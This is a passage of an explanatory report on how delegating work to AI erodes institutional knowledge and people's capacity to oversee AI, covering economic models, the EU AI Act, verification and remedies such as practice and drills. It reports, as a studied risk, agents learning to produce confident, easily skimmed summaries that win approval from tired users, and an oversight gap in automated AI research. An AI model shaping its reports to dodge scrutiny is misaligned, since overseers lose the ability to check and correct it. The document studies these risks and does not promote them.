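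### What changes inside one organization

An employer can deal with the main problem in the collapse model. An officer who works through a hard case by herself may ignore what her colleagues could learn from it, but the licensing office employs them too. It can pay her to spend an afternoon on the case and another hour explaining it to them. The office can also bring in general knowledge by hiring people or buying advice, as long as somebody elsewhere still produces it.

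However, the manager who decides how much to delegate may not be there when the bill arrives. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one decision-maker who sets how much a worker uses AI and knows exactly what this will do to the worker's skill. Skill changes according to

change in S = κ·[M·(1 − u) − S]

where S is the worker's skill, M is her full potential, u is the share of work she does with AI, and κ (kappa) is the speed of learning and forgetting. Someone who uses AI for half her work drifts towards half her potential.

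The table applies the paper's formulas to a moderately productive tool that helps novices and experts equally. The other settings come from one of the paper's charts. The table compares a decision-maker who looks about ten years ahead with one who looks about three years ahead.

| | Ten-year view | Three-year view |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 26% |
| Output at first, compared with no AI | 11% higher | 19% higher |
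| Output in the long run, compared with no AI | 2% lower | 7% lower |
| Time until output drops below its old level | About 7 years | About 4.5 years |

A manager who left after three years would have seen only gains. Even the patient decision-maker accepts a small permanent loss, because she values the early gains more. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only when the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. If the tool is productive enough, there is no long-run loss, because its output more than makes up for the missing skill.

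In this model, skill loss corrects itself if experts gain the most from AI, because a worker who loses skill gets less out of the tool and goes back to practising. If novices gain the most, the loss feeds on itself, because workers with little skill use AI heavily, lose more skill and then use it even more. In one example, workers who start below about a third of their potential end up with no skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. If the manager is slightly less patient, the threshold rises, and a worker who was above it can end up below it.

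The customer-support study found almost the reverse. Novices gained the most from the assistant, and they seemed to keep some of that gain when the assistant broke down. The equations rule this out because workers in them learn only when they work without AI.

In a related model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), low-skilled people who care about their future put in more effort than those who think only of today, but they too put in less effort as AI improves.

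### Giving up output to keep workers engaged

A firm that wants to preserve skill has to hold some work back from AI, even when AI would do it better. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models when this is worthwhile. In the model, a firm has an AI system that outperforms its workers but sometimes fails, and then a worker has to do the job alone. The firm chooses each worker's engagement, meaning the share of the work she handles. More engagement lowers current output but makes her more skilled later. In the final period, there is no later work for which to preserve skill, so a firm whose workers cannot leave gives everything to AI.

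They assume that workers learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails, because they need both good examples and practice on their own. A worker's skill holds steady when her engagement equals

γ / (φ·π + γ)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, φ (phi) is the speed of learning and γ (gamma) is the speed of erosion. With the speeds from one of their examples, a system that fails 45% of the time requires engagement of 57%. One that fails 5% of the time requires 92%. So as AI becomes more reliable, the firm has to involve workers in nearly everything to preserve their skill, just when it has least reason to. Practice on old cases could loosen this link, since staff would no longer have to wait for a failure.

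A worker who engages too little falls behind the AI, and the further behind she falls, the faster she loses skill.

A firm whose workers can't leave trains its least skilled workers the most, because they have the most to learn and cost less to employ. It trains them only up to a target level. The firm trains them less when the AI is less likely to fail, but better AI output doesn't change how much it trains them, because their skill matters only when the AI is off.

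Once workers can move to a rival, the firm may pay for skills that somebody else will use. But workers also prefer jobs that teach them something, so a firm with fixed pay scales can use engagement to attract them. Singh and colleagues find that mobility makes firms engage workers less if workers care little about learning. If they care a lot, engagement can rise and shift towards more skilled workers. Two identical firms may also take different roles, with one training people and the other hiring them.

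Their model concerns skills that any employer would value. A licensing officer can use her knowledge of licensing law in another city, but her memory of why her office refused to license a bar on a particular corner is worth little there. The fear of losing staff to rivals therefore gives an employer less reason to neglect institutional memory than to neglect general training, though the office still loses that memory when she leaves.

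### When an automated check fails

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) starts from a narrower question. If an organization relies on an automated checker to find a certain kind of error and the checker stops working, can the staff still find those errors themselves, and for how long? This ability is their verification capacity.

How much expertise reviewers need depends on the standard they must meet. Signal detection theory gives reviewers a score for how well they tell faulty work from sound work. If they may wrongly flag 5% of sound work, they need a score of 1.645 to catch half of the errors and 2.926 to catch 90%. The squared scores of independent sources of evidence add up, so the expertise required is the reviewers' squared score minus the squared score of untrained people, which is 0.25 in the illustration. Catching half of the errors therefore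 takes 2.46 units of expertise, and catching 90% takes 8.31, more than three times as much. Reviewers need less expertise if the organization accepts more false alarms.

How long the capacity lasts depends on the retention rate. If 10% fades each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organization must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.37 times what it needs, to meet the standard until the training works. Retraining people after the checker fails won't improve the decisions made in the meantime.

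Gan and Gan then simulate three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each loses 15% of its expertise per period, bears the full consequences of missed errors and plans ahead sensibly. The table shows the share of errors each catches.

| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
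| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker keeps no routine work for practice, because human skill adds little while the checker works. Its losses level off because it still pays for a little training. It also rebuilds quickly, since new training takes effect after one period. An office that needed a year to train a reviewer would stay exposed for much longer.

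The organization with the strongest checker also has the best record overall. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15% for the organization with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23% for the other. Which organization is better prepared depends on whether average performance or performance at the worst moment matters more. Guaranteeing that the organization with the strongest checker could always catch at least half of the errors would add about 15% to its costs.

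These figures come from assumed values, and the pattern depends on the checker and the reviewers being substitutes. If skilled reviewers benefit more from a good checker than unskilled ones do, a better checker may give the organization a reason to train its reviewers.

### Good results that hide the loss

In several of these models, performance peaks while the underlying ability declines. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this could mislead managers. They see plausible output from AI and conclude that it has replaced the ability that used to produce it, which Rohde calls masking. They then hire fewer people and rely more on outside suppliers. Erosion follows later, as tacit knowledge disappears and fewer apprentices are trained. Managers can do all this in good faith, because wage savings appear in the accounts immediately and the loss of judgement does not.

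Rohde's paper synthesizes other research and contains no new data. It relies on studies of AI-written code that people had to correct heavily, including one from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. That weakens the claim that the output is worse than it looks, but not the claim about hidden loss, which may be larger when the output really is good, as it was for the organization with the strongest checker.

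The argument cannot be disproved if poor results count as evidence that AI has damaged an organization and good results count as evidence that the damage is hidden. The only way to test it is to take the tool away for a day and see how well people work without it.

### What nobody has measured

The models predict the same direction for many effects but can't show how large they are in a real office. Nobody appears to have measured the following when staff delegate analysis and drafting to AI.

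| Unmeasured quantity | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| How sharply people cut back on learning when it pays less | Whether shared knowledge levels off or collapses |
| How much of what people learn from their own cases would help others | How much everyone loses when they stop |
| How fast expertise fades, and how long it takes to train a replacement | How large a reserve of skilled people an organization needs |
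| How much people learn from work they do with AI | How much work they need to do without it |
| How far people choose jobs for the skills they would gain | Whether competition for staff leads to more training or less |
| How quickly an assistant's own answers find their way back into its training data | Whether one shared assistant improves on none |

Researchers often carry assumed values from one paper to the next. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), for example, keeps Caosun and Aral's equations and their reasonable guess that managers look three years ahead.

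Some of these quantities would be hard to measure even in an organization willing to be tested. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would measure the squared score of their middle organization's reviewers with a standard error of about 0.8. One period without practice would lower that score by only 0.37, so a single test of this size could easily miss the loss.

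## What human oversight of AI requires people to know

When an organization delegates work to an AI model, it usually makes someone responsible for checking the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. To intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough control to act on it.

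They distinguish three forms of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, she finds faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. In what they call synergy, she corrects faulty outputs and keeps the sound ones, so that she and the system do better together than either would alone. All three require her to know the work, and much of that knowledge is institutional memory.

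### One correction in five steps

Suppose a model in the licensing office drafts a report that recommends approving a rooftop bar. It proposes to skip the second site visit, because the first found no problems and the manual gives no reason for another. This would be a mistake, and to prevent it an officer has to get through five steps:

1. She notices that something is off. Every statement in the report is true, but she has handled enough rooftop bars to miss the second visit.
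2. She knows the reason behind the usual practice. First visits take place in the daytime, and nobody can tell from them how far the noise will carry at night. Without this reason, she couldn't tell whether the model had dropped a safeguard or a pointless habit.
3. She finds someone who can judge the case. She doesn't know how sound will travel from this particular roof, but she knows which colleague in environmental health does.
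4. She has an alternative. She can arrange a visit on a Friday night, or draft a licence that closes the roof at ten for the first summer.
5. She has the authority and time to use it. Her role allows her to hold up a report, and she doesn't have forty others to sign that afternoon.

| Step | What it draws on | How delegation could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Tacit knowledge from handling cases | She reads finished reports and handles few cases herself |
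| Knowing the reason | Records of past decisions, or people who remember them | Unrecorded reasons are lost when those people leave |
| Finding a judge | Transactive memory | Staff ask the model first and lose track of who knows what |
| Having an alternative | Practised know-how | She rarely has to work out a solution herself |
| Authority and time | Roles and office culture | Managers expect faster approvals because drafts arrive faster |

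A good archive helps most with the second step. If the office recorded why it makes second visits, an assistant can quickly tell her. But she has to notice the missing visit before she can ask about it, unless somebody has set up the system to flag such omissions.

A failure at any step can let the mistake through. If the officer succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, she will correct 59% of mistakes like this one. If her chance of noticing drops to 50%, she will correct 33%. A real officer can partly make up for a failure at one step, since she may not know the reason for a practice but still ask someone who does.

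Knowledge is only part of what an overseer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over one's own behaviour, and the intention to do the job properly. An expert who is tired doesn't meet the third condition, even if she remembers everything she needs to know.

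In workshops that Faas and colleagues held with psychologists and computer scientists, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to check borderline grades or look where they thought the system was weak. They also wanted to compare notes with other overseers. There were only four workshops, and the study examined how people experienced the task rather than how many errors they caught. But looking where a system is weak requires knowing both the system and the subject, so having less time may increase the expertise people need.

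### When a better model lets more errors through

Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the 500 errors, so 100 get through. The office then switches to a model that gets only 2% wrong, or 200 cases. At first the reviewers still catch 80% of the errors, but after some years with little to correct, they catch only 40%, so 120 get through.

| | Errors made | Share caught | Errors that get through |
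|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, practised reviewers | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Better model, practised reviewers | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Better model, reviewers out of practice | 200 | 40% | 120 |

The figures are hypothetical, but the arithmetic holds for any others. If N is the number of cases, e the model's error rate and c the share of errors that reviewers catch, then

errors that get through = N·e·(1 − c)

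In the example, the new model's error rate is 2.5 times lower, but the share of errors that reviewers miss has tripled, from 20% to 60%. The better model would still win in any of these situations:

- It gets 2% of cases wrong, and the reviewers catch more than half of the errors.
- The reviewers catch 40%, and it gets fewer than about 1.7% of cases wrong.
- It gets fewer than 1% of cases wrong. It then lets fewer errors through than the old arrangement even if the reviewers catch nothing.

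As models improve, the third situation should become more common, at least for routine work. But an office can be sure it has reached that point only if somebody can recognize the errors. If it counts only the errors its reviewers find, it will record 400 with the old model and 80 with the new one. Errors will seem to have fallen by four-fifths, even though the number that reach applicants has risen by a fifth.

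Reviewers' catch rate can fall even if they have lost no skill. Suppose the old model made 400 obvious errors, which reviewers caught, and 100 subtle ones, which they missed. If the new model makes 100 of each kind, the same reviewers' catch rate will fall from 80% to 50%. As models improve, the obvious errors probably disappear first, so the remaining errors take more expertise to find.

Objections also become less likely to be right. If reviewers wrongly object to 5% of sound cases, 46% of their objections to the old model's work are correct. With the new model and reviewers who are out of practice, only 14% are. A reviewer whose objections are wrong six times out of seven may well stop objecting. She may also make the results worse if colleagues accept her mistaken corrections. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together often did worse than the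 better of the two alone (cited in Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). Most of those experiments used simple systems that predate current language models, and the results varied widely.

The formula treats every error as equal and separate, but models tend to repeat their mistakes. If 60 of the 120 missed errors come from one misreading of the noise policy, a reviewer who notices it once can get all 60 corrected. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and change the system. It may be the most valuable thing an experienced reviewer does, but the number of errors she catches in a day does not measure it.

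### The supervision paradox

The drop from 80% to 40% was an assumption. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that such a decline is likely because using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

An agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than its user can read them, and she has her own work to finish. As she approves one request after another, she gradually stops reading them closely and starts using shortcuts. In one study, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The user also does less of the underlying work, so she loses the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge warned in 1983 about plant operators.

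Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in training. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. A tired user approves quickly, especially if the summary is confident and easy to skim. If the company trains the agent on those approvals, the agent will produce more such summaries, and users will have even less reason to look closely. The paper presents this loop as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

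The position paper relies on other people's studies, some of which are weak. One of them, the brain-recording study of essay writers, has since drawn a published comment about problems in its analysis and reporting, according to Margondai and colleagues. The studies also mostly concern people who used AI to get a task done. An officer whose whole job was to check reports, and who had enough time to go back to the files, would still get plenty of practice in analysis. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the slogan, which is that people lose the ability to oversee AI when they mostly approve its work.

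Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but must authorize an agent's actions, which is harder to do well. They leave out some evidence for the objection. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Two analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' skills.

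These results are reassuring about general mental fitness, but less so about expertise in a particular job. Pupils with calculators still had teachers who made them learn mathematics, and an officer can be mentally fit and still not know why rooftop bars need a second visit. Margondai and colleagues also suggest that generative AI could be different because earlier tools took over storage and calculation, whereas it also composes the argument. They regard this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

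The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but note that people need judgement to use an explanation and that explanations can be wrong. People may also not read them, as happened at the Finnish accounting firm.

The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become more reliable at doing what people want. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such systems yet, and another is that the people a system serves may want conflicting things. The first reply becomes weaker with each generation of models, and for routine errors the arithmetic above supports the objection once a model is reliable enough. The second reply should last longer, since a resident who wants to sleep and a bar owner who wants to stay open disagree about more than facts.

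### The oversight gap in AI research

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, so errors in this work could affect every organization that uses the new models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) analyse how automating AI research would affect oversight of it. They define the oversight gap as the oversight the research needs minus the oversight people achieve. They also consider a company's capacity for oversight, which includes its expertise, staff and monitoring tools. A company can have this capacity and not use it, for instance to save money.

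| | How automation could narrow the gap | How automation could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | Models make fewer errors than people | There is more work to check, and each decision matters more |
| Oversight capacity | Researchers have more time, detailed logs and better tools | There are fewer researchers, and they lose hands-on understanding |
| Oversight achieved | Companies can monitor agents continuously, which staff would not accept | People give agents instructions and don't supervise the work |

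The volume of work to review could be a serious problem by itself. Anthropic's engineers, for example, were merging eight times as much code a day in 2026 as in 2024. If each change needs as much review as before, AI tools have to do seven-eighths of the reviewing to keep each engineer's share the same. Many changes may need less review than they used to, and it is possible for tools to take over that much of the work. But engineers would then also have to review the tools, which requires a different kind of knowledge.

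Some expertise in AI research is tacit. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring a large training run can involve rules of thumb and on-the-spot decisions. Someone who has watched several runs fail will recognize early signs of trouble that a newcomer would miss. If agents monitor the runs, fewer researchers will have that experience when an agent misjudges one.

The paper proposes 14 measures but reports no results for them. One would track how many AI-produced outputs turn out to have defects, how much review each had received, and when someone found the defect. If the number of defective outputs rose, the company would know that the gap had widened, but not whether the models had become worse, the reviewers busier or their expertise weaker.

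Another proposed experiment comes closer to measuring lost expertise. It would compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone on the same research tasks. If a company repeated it over several years, a decline in the scores of people working alone could be a sign of that loss. But Chan and colleagues point out that the results are hard to compare over time because participants differ in skill.

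### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes remote biometric identification and some safety components of products. The duties of the companies that provide these systems are in Article 14 (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). They must design each system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, do the following:

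- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output, which is known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Exceptions can apply for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

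Organizations that use high-risk systems also have duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The main ones were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. High-risk systems for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of those needed, on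 quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Neither article requires an organization to check whether its overseers stay competent. An officer could qualify in 2028 and approve a system's recommendations for five years without being tested again. A court might decide that an overseer who has lost the "necessary competence" no longer meets the requirement, but the organization would first have to discover the loss. The same regulation also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Employers must now "support the development" of this understanding but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

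The Act also covers the five steps unevenly. Article 14 is mostly about understanding the AI system and being able to stop it. To correct the report on the rooftop bar, though, the officer needed to know why her office makes a second visit and which colleague could judge the noise. The "competence" in Article 26 could include such knowledge, but an employer could easily take it to mean only a training course on the software. The employer must also keep logs, but these record what the system did, not why an officer overruled it.

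Critics have found other weaknesses. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on providers and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause the bias. An opinion article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that respond to the competence requirement by pointing to an organization chart, which shows who is supposed to oversee a system but not whether they are able to.

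The licensing office might not have these duties, because the European Union's amending regulation appears to treat tools that assess permit and licence applications as an example of AI outside the high-risk category.

### Policies that assume oversight works

Governments outside the EU also rely on human overseers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about two controversial types of risk-scoring tool in the United States. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows its agencies to use facial recognition for some important decisions only with "meaningful human review".

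Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and the research they do cite usually concerns its limits. Second, as a result, requiring human review makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for the system's errors to front-line staff.

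As an alternative, he proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

The evidence for the first flaw predates current language models. Reviewers can now ask a system to explain its output or find the relevant rule, which may help some of them. But the tools have also become more persuasive. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to show that reviewers do better, which seems reasonable.

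One approval before adoption would not detect skill erosion, however, because the first reviewers will have learned the work without the system. The agency would have to repeat the test every few years, preferably with people who joined after it adopted the system.

### Letting machines do the checking

These problems would matter much less if machines could check the work instead. An AI reviewer can read every case in full and does not get tired. Suppose a second model reviews the better model's work at the licensing office and catches 90% of its 200 errors. Then 20 errors get through, compared with 120 when out-of-practice officers do the review.

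The result depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If the second model would also make half of the 200 errors, it may miss all 100 of those. It then catches 90 of the other 100, leaving 110 errors. If the officers still catch 40% of these, 66 get through. So people who are much worse than the AI reviewer can still be useful if they notice errors it misses.

Machine-checked proofs go further because they don't require anyone to judge each output. Somebody first writes a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what a program must or must not do. A person or an AI model then writes a mathematical proof that the program satisfies the specification, and a separate program checks every step. If the proof passes, nobody needs to read it or know who or what wrote it.

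Until recently such proofs took too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

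These proofs replace human understanding for the properties they cover. A programmer who has never learned to look for memory errors loses nothing if a proof has ruled them out. The proofs also remove the problem in the verification-capacity model, where staff have to step in when the automated checker fails. Once a proof has passed, it remains valid as long as the program and its surroundings stay the same.

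Programmers have given up detailed understanding before without much harm. Chan and colleagues compare AI-assisted oversight to higher-level programming languages, which let people write complex software without writing the processor's instructions themselves. Most programmers today couldn't read those instructions, and the tools that produce them rarely make mistakes.

### Who writes and judges the specification

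A proof covers only what is in the specification. One of Anthropic's examples is a proof about a library for RISC-V chips, a type of processor. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library, which do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a strong guarantee, but someone still has to know whether the real product runs several tasks at once, whether it will receive larger inputs, and whether a memory error is the failure that matters most, which all depend on how people will use it.

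A specification can go wrong when the people writing it don't know about a step in the work. At the Finnish accounting firm, an automated check could easily have confirmed that every client's depreciation differences were in the accounts, but some of the accountants didn't know that this step existed, so they could not have asked for the check.

A model could also help here by reading the tax rules, listing what a correct set of accounts must contain and pointing out the missing step. It could translate a formal rule into cases that people can judge: "Under this rule, the café on Mill Street would have to close its courtyard at nine. Is that what you want?" An officer who couldn't have written the rule may still know at once that the answer is no. Reading a page of rules or a dozen test cases takes far less time than reading a thousand reports, so an organization might need fewer experts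 than it does now.

Software could do much of the checking in the licensing office. It can confirm that a report cites the current noise limit, that the sums are right and that the applicant has paid the fee. It can also flag any rooftop bar that hasn't had a second visit, if someone has made that visit a rule. A reasonable closing time for a particular street is harder to specify. The office can write down a standard, but the people who review it need to know when it no longer suits the street.

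Margondai and colleagues expect the human role to shift from producing work to specifying and verifying it. They find signs of this shift in experiments, but hardly any yet in data on jobs. The comparison with programming languages is also limited, because programmers who stopped writing the processor's instructions still wrote the program itself, and so stayed in practice at deciding what it should do. If a model drafts the specification too, staff will only be approving it. Nobody appears to have tested how long people who only approve specifications can still spot a gap in one.

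## Ways to keep knowledge in use and what they cost

People who only approve a model's work, or the specification for it, may lose the ability to notice what is missing. Most remedies have them do some of the work themselves, so the organization produces less than it could with AI. The remedies also protect different things. Practice preserves a skill, for example, but it does not record why the office made a decision ten years ago.

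### Practice without the model

Airlines have more experience with this problem than most employers. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert from the US aviation regulator, reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that every pilot should be fully capable of flying manually, and that airlines should identify suitable occasions to do so on ordinary flights.

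The European regulator is more cautious about practising with passengers on board. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) advises airlines to consider the weather, traffic and the crew's experience first, and to use flight data to track how far hand-flown flights deviate from normal precision. Practice therefore takes time and sacrifices some safety, because automation is more precise and leaves pilots freer to monitor the flight. All this guidance is voluntary. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude.

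Some evidence suggests that practice helps maintain skills. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total experience did. Nobody assigned the pilots their amount of practice, so those who flew more by hand may also have been more motivated. Hand-flying a route that the computer still works out would also mostly exercise hand control, the skill that held up better in Casner's study. Similarly, officers who wrote reports by hand from a model's analysis would mostly practice writing, when they also need to practice analysis.

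Some rules on practice are binding. Gan and Gan report that a nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and every operator takes an annual operating test. The rules for manual flying are much looser. In 2013 the FAA encouraged pilots to fly manually, but in 2016 a government auditor found that the agency could not determine how often they did.

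The retention formula gives a rough estimate of the extra time the licensing office, which handles ten difficult applications a month, would need to keep its officers in practice. Assume that each application takes a fully practised officer ten hours by hand or two hours with the model, and that officers learn nothing from the applications they delegate. The table shows the long-run results for the office.

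| Applications done without the model | Total hours a month | Extra time that unaided work takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 68% |
| 5 | 73 | 25% |
| 8 | 90 | 7% |
| 10 | 100 | None |

Doing five applications by hand instead of two takes 23 hours a month and removes well over half of the loss. The office might get the same protection in less time if it chose instructive cases. A weekly day without AI is simpler to organize but may work less well, because people can put off the hard cases until the next day. Having an officer handle every fifth late-night application without the model would prevent this.

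Staff can also practise on old cases, as the Finnish accountants did when they relearned their work. In medical education, a meta-analysis cited by Gan and Gan found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. With an old licence application, the office can look up what happened afterwards, and a trainee's mistake harms nobody. But standards change, so officers still need some current cases.

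### Drills for an outage

A drill tests whether people can take over and whether the plan for taking over makes sense. Gan and Gan propose an exercise that covers the whole period until the tool works again or help arrives. The licensing office could switch off its model for three days and record which applications officers decided, which they postponed and how long each took. The cases should resemble those a real failure would bring. For example, if the model failed because the city had just rewritten its noise rules, officers would face unfamiliar cases.

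The office can also plan to have reviewers flag more work during an outage. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the checker first fails, the reviewers with the least practice catch 21.5% of errors if they may wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they may wrongly flag 20%. At the higher rate, 15 more of every 100 sound applications would wait for a second look. That is worthwhile for an office whose applicants can wait a week, but not for an ambulance service.

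Drills reduce output for a few days. They reveal lost skills more than they restore them, since three days a year is very little practice.

### Reasons in the words of the person who decided

Software teams keep architecture decision records, short notes on why they built something a certain way. The practitioners reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues recommend writing down what problem a change solves, why the team chose this approach, what else it considered and which unusual cases it knows about. Some suggest extracting the reasons from conversations with an AI agent, which takes less work but captures only what someone told the agent.

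The person responsible can best guard against plausible but false reasons by writing the note before seeing the model's answer. The head of the licensing office might write: "Inclined to refuse. The sergeant says the owner's last bar had fights most weekends." If the model then drafts a refusal on other grounds, the real reason is already in the file. If she changes her mind, she can add a line explaining why.

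Some of the practitioners also recommend forming a view before asking AI. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite, supports the general idea. It found that designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. It doesn't show whether notes made this way help a colleague who reads them five years later.

A note takes perhaps five minutes, about 1% of the eight hours that the model saves on a difficult application. The legal risk may be a bigger drawback, because an applicant's lawyer could obtain the note, and officials who expect this will write something bland. An office could lower the risk by training staff to record reasons they would be willing to defend, which is good practice anyway. People who have committed themselves in writing may also dismiss a model's better answer.

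### Explanations and quizzes before acceptance

Many of the practitioners want teams to check that they understand AI-written code before accepting it. One rule is that at least one person must fully understand each change. Another is that people should never generate more code than they can review in one sitting, which directly limits output. One developer set up an agent to quiz its user and block the code until the user could explain it.

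Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, uses a similar quiz. Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, expects agents to get better at checking their own work, so he gives another reason to understand it. People who don't know how a system works will struggle to think of good ways to develop it. He proposes the following:

- Explanations. An agent describes how the system worked before, what the change is for and then the change itself, in an order that makes sense to a reader.
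- Quizzes. Each explanation ends with five questions, and Litt does not send code to colleagues until he can answer them. He does the same when he reviews theirs.
- Micro-worlds. These are small interactive programs for exploring how something works. Litt could not judge a script that Claude had written to move his website to a new framework. Claude then built him a control panel on which he carried out the move step by step, with the old and new sites side by side.
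- Shared spaces. Agents put their plans on pages where the whole team can comment, so that people develop a common picture of the work.

An office could use all of these. A micro-world for a bar licence might let an officer change the closing time and see which conditions and earlier cases become relevant.

These are one developer's habits, and Litt reports no test of their effect. He also acknowledges a bias, since Notion sells software for shared pages. Other research supports quizzes more than explanations alone. People in Grinschgl's experiment remembered more when they expected a test, whereas students who asked a coding agent to explain its work scored poorly.

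A quiz written by the model can only cover information the model has, so it would leave out the sergeant's call. A colleague who asks even one question of her own might bring it up. At 20 minutes a report, a quiz would use about 4% of the time the model saves. It would take far less time than doing the case by hand, but the officer would also learn less because she wouldn't have had to find the answer herself.

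### Training successors

None of this helps if the people who understand the work leave without successors. An office can reserve some tasks for juniors even though a model would do them faster. A junior officer drafts the report before she sees the model's version, and a senior colleague marks up her draft. The office could give juniors the applications it already keeps away from the model, rather than set aside more work for training. But the senior officers would then get less practice.

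Pairing two people on a case takes more staff time, but each learns what the other knows, and if one leaves, the other still remembers the case. Some practitioners suggest pairing a developer with an AI agent that proposes code for the developer to type. Judging by the Trio experiment, the typing itself teaches little. Others recommend that two colleagues retype the code together, in which case any benefit probably comes from their discussion.

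Tavantzis and colleagues also report advice to rotate reviewers and the owners of each part of a system, so that more than one person can explain it. Rotation slows the work while people learn, and if people move too often, nobody gets to know a subject well. It can also hide mistakes when a manager moves on before anyone has examined a failed project. Having the old and new officers handle cases together for a month would reduce both problems, but it would take up a month of one officer's time.

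### Conferences and hiring committees ask for explanations

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will test whether authors understand their papers by requiring each 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. AI now lets people prove important results that they may not be able to explain. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC organizers say they expect such authors to struggle with basic questions about their own papers. Authors may use AI in their research if they disclose it.

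Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the speaker, who may use AI to prepare the talk but not to give it. The organizers describe the rules as experiments and say they still judge submissions mainly on the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

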